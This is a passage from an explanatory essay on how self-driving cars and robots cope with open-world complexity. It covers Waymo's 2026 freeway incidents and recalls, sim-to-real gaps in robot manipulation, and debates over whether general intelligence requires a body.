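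Waymo had the most trouble on freeways in 2026. It paused freeway rides in May after cars entered work zones. Some had driven past signs marking the ramps as closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company updated its software, and at the end of July *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the cars were about to return.

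Then in November, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

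Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

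All of these failures involved situations that someone could have listed in advance. Roadworks are among the most common changes to a road, and Waymo had known about the problem since May. The car at the intersection seems to have lost track of a person it could no longer see, which is the kind of uncertainty that belief states were designed to represent. School buses are even more familiar. Federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars passed stopped buses with flashing lights, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company had deployed a fix.

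The calculation about rare events assumed that engineers solve each kind of event after the fleet first encounters it. These cases suggest this is too optimistic, because even a simply named category such as "lane closure" varies a lot. This gives some support to the view that the open world is harder to handle than a list of the kinds of events in it would suggest.

The crash statistics are evidence on the other side. They show that software can drive more safely than people in unscripted city traffic, so it doesn't need a complete list of what might happen. The two findings are compatible because an average depends mostly on common causes of crashes, such as distraction and misjudged turns. Driving into an empty work zone usually causes no crash, so it barely affects the average, but the same mistake could kill a road worker in an occupied one.

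The freeway trouble also shows that a road can look simple and still be hard to drive safely. Doctor and colleagues treat highway driving as simpler than city driving, and freeways have fewer kinds of object and no crossing pedestrians. But a car that misses a closure sign on a freeway is moving fast and may have nowhere safe to stop.

The comparison with people comes out differently on Chollet's measure, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. California requires learner drivers under 18 to practise for 50 hours, which might cover 1,500 miles. Waymo's software has driven hundreds of millions of miles on the road and tens of billions in simulation. The teenager crashes more but has learned to drive from far less practice, though with the help of 16 years of experience with people, objects and signs.

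### How Waymo prepares for the unexpected

Detailed maps are one of several parts of Waymo's service that reduce how much the car has to work out for itself. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these maps as a "prior", or starting expectation, which the car combines with what its cameras, lidar and radar detect. The map covers what stays the same, so the computer can focus on what is new. At a lane closure, though, the map is out of date, and the car has to rely more on its sensors.

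Waymo practises rare events in simulation before its cars meet them on the road. The other simulated vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves, which recorded traffic cannot do. A separate AI system on board also checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. But this check can keep the car out of a closed lane only if some part of the car's overall system has recognized that the lane is closed.

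When a self-driving car's software can't resolve a situation confidently, it can send a request to a staff member, who looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. This works badly if many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. By Waymo's account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some sent requests for confirmation, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked streets. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman's objection to planning for such events one car at a time. If 98% of the cars in a fleet of 1,000 handle a blackout correctly, 20 cars still get into trouble at the same time.

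Waymo limits where its cars go. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company begins with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. Employees usually ride before the public does. Before the November suspension, passengers could use freeways in only five of Waymo's operating areas. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

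In Savage's terms, the company reduces a large world to a smaller one. Roli and colleagues could therefore argue that people still do the part of driving that no algorithm can. But human drivers get similar help from road engineers, police officers and the crews that close mountain passes in snow. It would be more informative to measure how often the cars need help per mile and whether that rate falls as they enter new cities.

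### Why robots do worse outside the simulator

Unlike a car, which has to avoid hitting things, a kitchen robot has to touch things in almost every task, and this contact is difficult to simulate. When a robot plugs something in, an error of a millimetre determines whether the plug slides into the socket or jams, and the forces change abruptly when the two touch. Simulators usually simplify how surfaces bend and stick. Cloth, food and cables are even harder to simulate because they change shape.

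A skill that worked in simulation can also fail when the friction is different. To hold a 300-gram glass between two fingertips, a robot has to press with about 2.5 newtons on each side if the coefficient of friction is 0.6. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3, the robot needs about 5 newtons. A robot that learned to press with 3 newtons will drop the wet glass, but always pressing with 20 newtons may break something more delicate.

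Real sensors add noise, and a robot's own hand often hides the object it is holding. Robots also respond with a delay. If a robot takes a tenth of a second to respond to a camera image, a cup that has just been dropped falls 5 centimetres in that time. A robot trained in a simulator that supplies perfect, immediate information learns to depend on that information.

Varying these conditions in training works well for some skills. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, without cameras and only on rigid ground. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which was in the simulator. This is good evidence that varied training can produce skills that work beyond the variations engineers thought of.

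Getting robots to handle objects with their hands has been harder. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand finished 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% when it needed 26. A standard program worked out which turns to make, so the hard part was physically handling the cube.

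### Robots in factories and unfamiliar homes

Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The robot faced the friction and delay of real factory work, but a production line is one of the more closed physical environments because its managers decide which parts arrive and where. If the figure applies to each part and the robot handles one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the robot can notice a failure and try again.

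General-purpose language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, a small enough sample that its true success rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower. The same model scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can work out what to do in a new situation cannot necessarily move a body through it. The simulation also left out the difficulties of real contact and real sensors.

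Homes are a better test of open-ended complexity. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published *π0.5*, which describes a two-armed robot on wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It followed general instructions, such as "put the dishes in the sink", for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web.

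The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. Performance in new homes improved as the number grew, and with about 100 homes it came close to that of a robot trained in the test home. This is more direct evidence than XLand that variety closes the gap, because the homes were real. But the chores were familiar, the scores gave credit for partly finished jobs, and the robot still made mistakes in planning and movement. The result is also old for this field, so it is weak evidence of how well the best robots of December 2026 would do.

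### Moravec and Brooks

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that evolution has refined animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, and that these skills feel effortless because so much of the brain supports them. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard even though it may need much less computation.

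Moravec did not think the difficulty was permanent. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. His observation still describes quite well the order in which AI has progressed, since Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could do a cleaner's job in an arbitrary house. But robots may also lag because AI has had less physical data to learn from. The internet holds an enormous record of what people have written and almost no record of the forces their fingers applied.

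Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks that current methods will fail because this record is missing. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes companies that hope to teach robots to use their hands from videos of people working. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and videos don't show what they detect. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in about seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the person took about four times as long, despite being able to see and having a lifetime of practice.

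He also argues that earlier successes with large datasets relied on decades of work on how to capture the data. Engineers knew how to record and compress speech while keeping what listeners need, but nobody has a comparable method for touch. He therefore objects to the data that companies collect, and does not claim that learning is the wrong approach or that no algorithm could make a robot dexterous.

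One reply is that many chores may not need much touch. *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) describes a robot with simple grippers and no sense of touch that a person could use to cook a meal by remote control. If a human mind can do this through cameras and grippers, better software should be able to do it too. The numb-fingered volunteer also lit the match eventually. This reply is convincing for loading a dishwasher but less so for threading a needle or helping a frail person out of bed.

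Others expect enough robot data to solve the problem, as enough text did for language. In November 2025, the company Generalist reported in *GEN-0* that it had collected 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It found that its models improved predictably with more data and computing power, much as language models do.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, doubts that collecting data this way will be fast enough. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist's 270,000 hours amount to about 31 years. An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects may not be equally useful, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough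 to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Waymo's fleet grew in roughly this way, but a company can't put robots in thousands of kitchens until they are useful and safe there.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that developing AGI requires embodiment. They consider the objection that movement belongs to robotics and that AGI concerns only learning, planning and reasoning. They reply that the same argument could remove vision and language from the definition, until only abstract reasoning was left. Early AI research made that simplification and so left out many of the difficulties that mattered.

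They also say that planning depends on the body. To choose a feasible route through a building, a system must take into account the height of the doorways and how much weight the floor can bear, and a robot the size of a truck needs a different route from one the size of a child. This shows that a planner needs to know about bodies, but not that it needs to have one. An architect can design a factory for forklifts without being able to drive one. People who are paralysed from the neck down can still plan, learn and run organizations, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence.

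Their argument about evidence is stronger. They predict that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced that a system has AGI until it has successfully operated a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. A written question about common sense leaves out most of what a person in the situation would have to notice. A robot's surroundings include all of those missing details, and the robot can't restart its surroundings when something goes wrong.

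But a physical demonstration can be convincing without being necessary. A months-long test in a real office would also expose an AI to things the test's designers hadn't thought of, and the AI wouldn't need a body to take it. Tan and Jaiswal's own definition of embodiment allows a virtual environment, as long as the agent senses it and acts in it.

The importance of robotics to AGI therefore depends on how AGI is defined. A system with poor manual dexterity could still meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. But under a definition based on occupations, a system that can explain how to replace a fuse box but can't physically do it would fall short.
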